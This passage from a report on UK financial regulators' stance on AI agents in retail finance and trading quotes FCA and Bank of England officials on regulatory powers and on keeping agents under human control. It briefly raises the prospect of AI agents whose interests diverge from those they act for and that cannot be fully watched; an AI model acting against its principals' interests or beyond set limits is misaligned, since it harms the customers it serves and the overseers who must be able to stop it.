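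The authorities did not agree on whether they needed more power. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, said in July that the regulator would need greater authority to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee that his priority was to make full use of its existing powers. In a speech published on 11 November, as he was leaving the FPC, Hall compared AI agents to human agents, to whom people have always delegated work and whose interests have never perfectly matched their employers'. He stressed governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules, and did not call for new ones.

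Bailey told Politico in late November that AI must stay under human control and that lawmakers should set its limits, according to Sabah's *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026). His deputy had said in June that people could not realistically oversee every action an agent takes. The two statements are compatible if human control means setting limits beforehand and being able to stop an agent that causes harm. For trading agents, the authorities had not yet said what those limits should be or who should be able to stop an agent.
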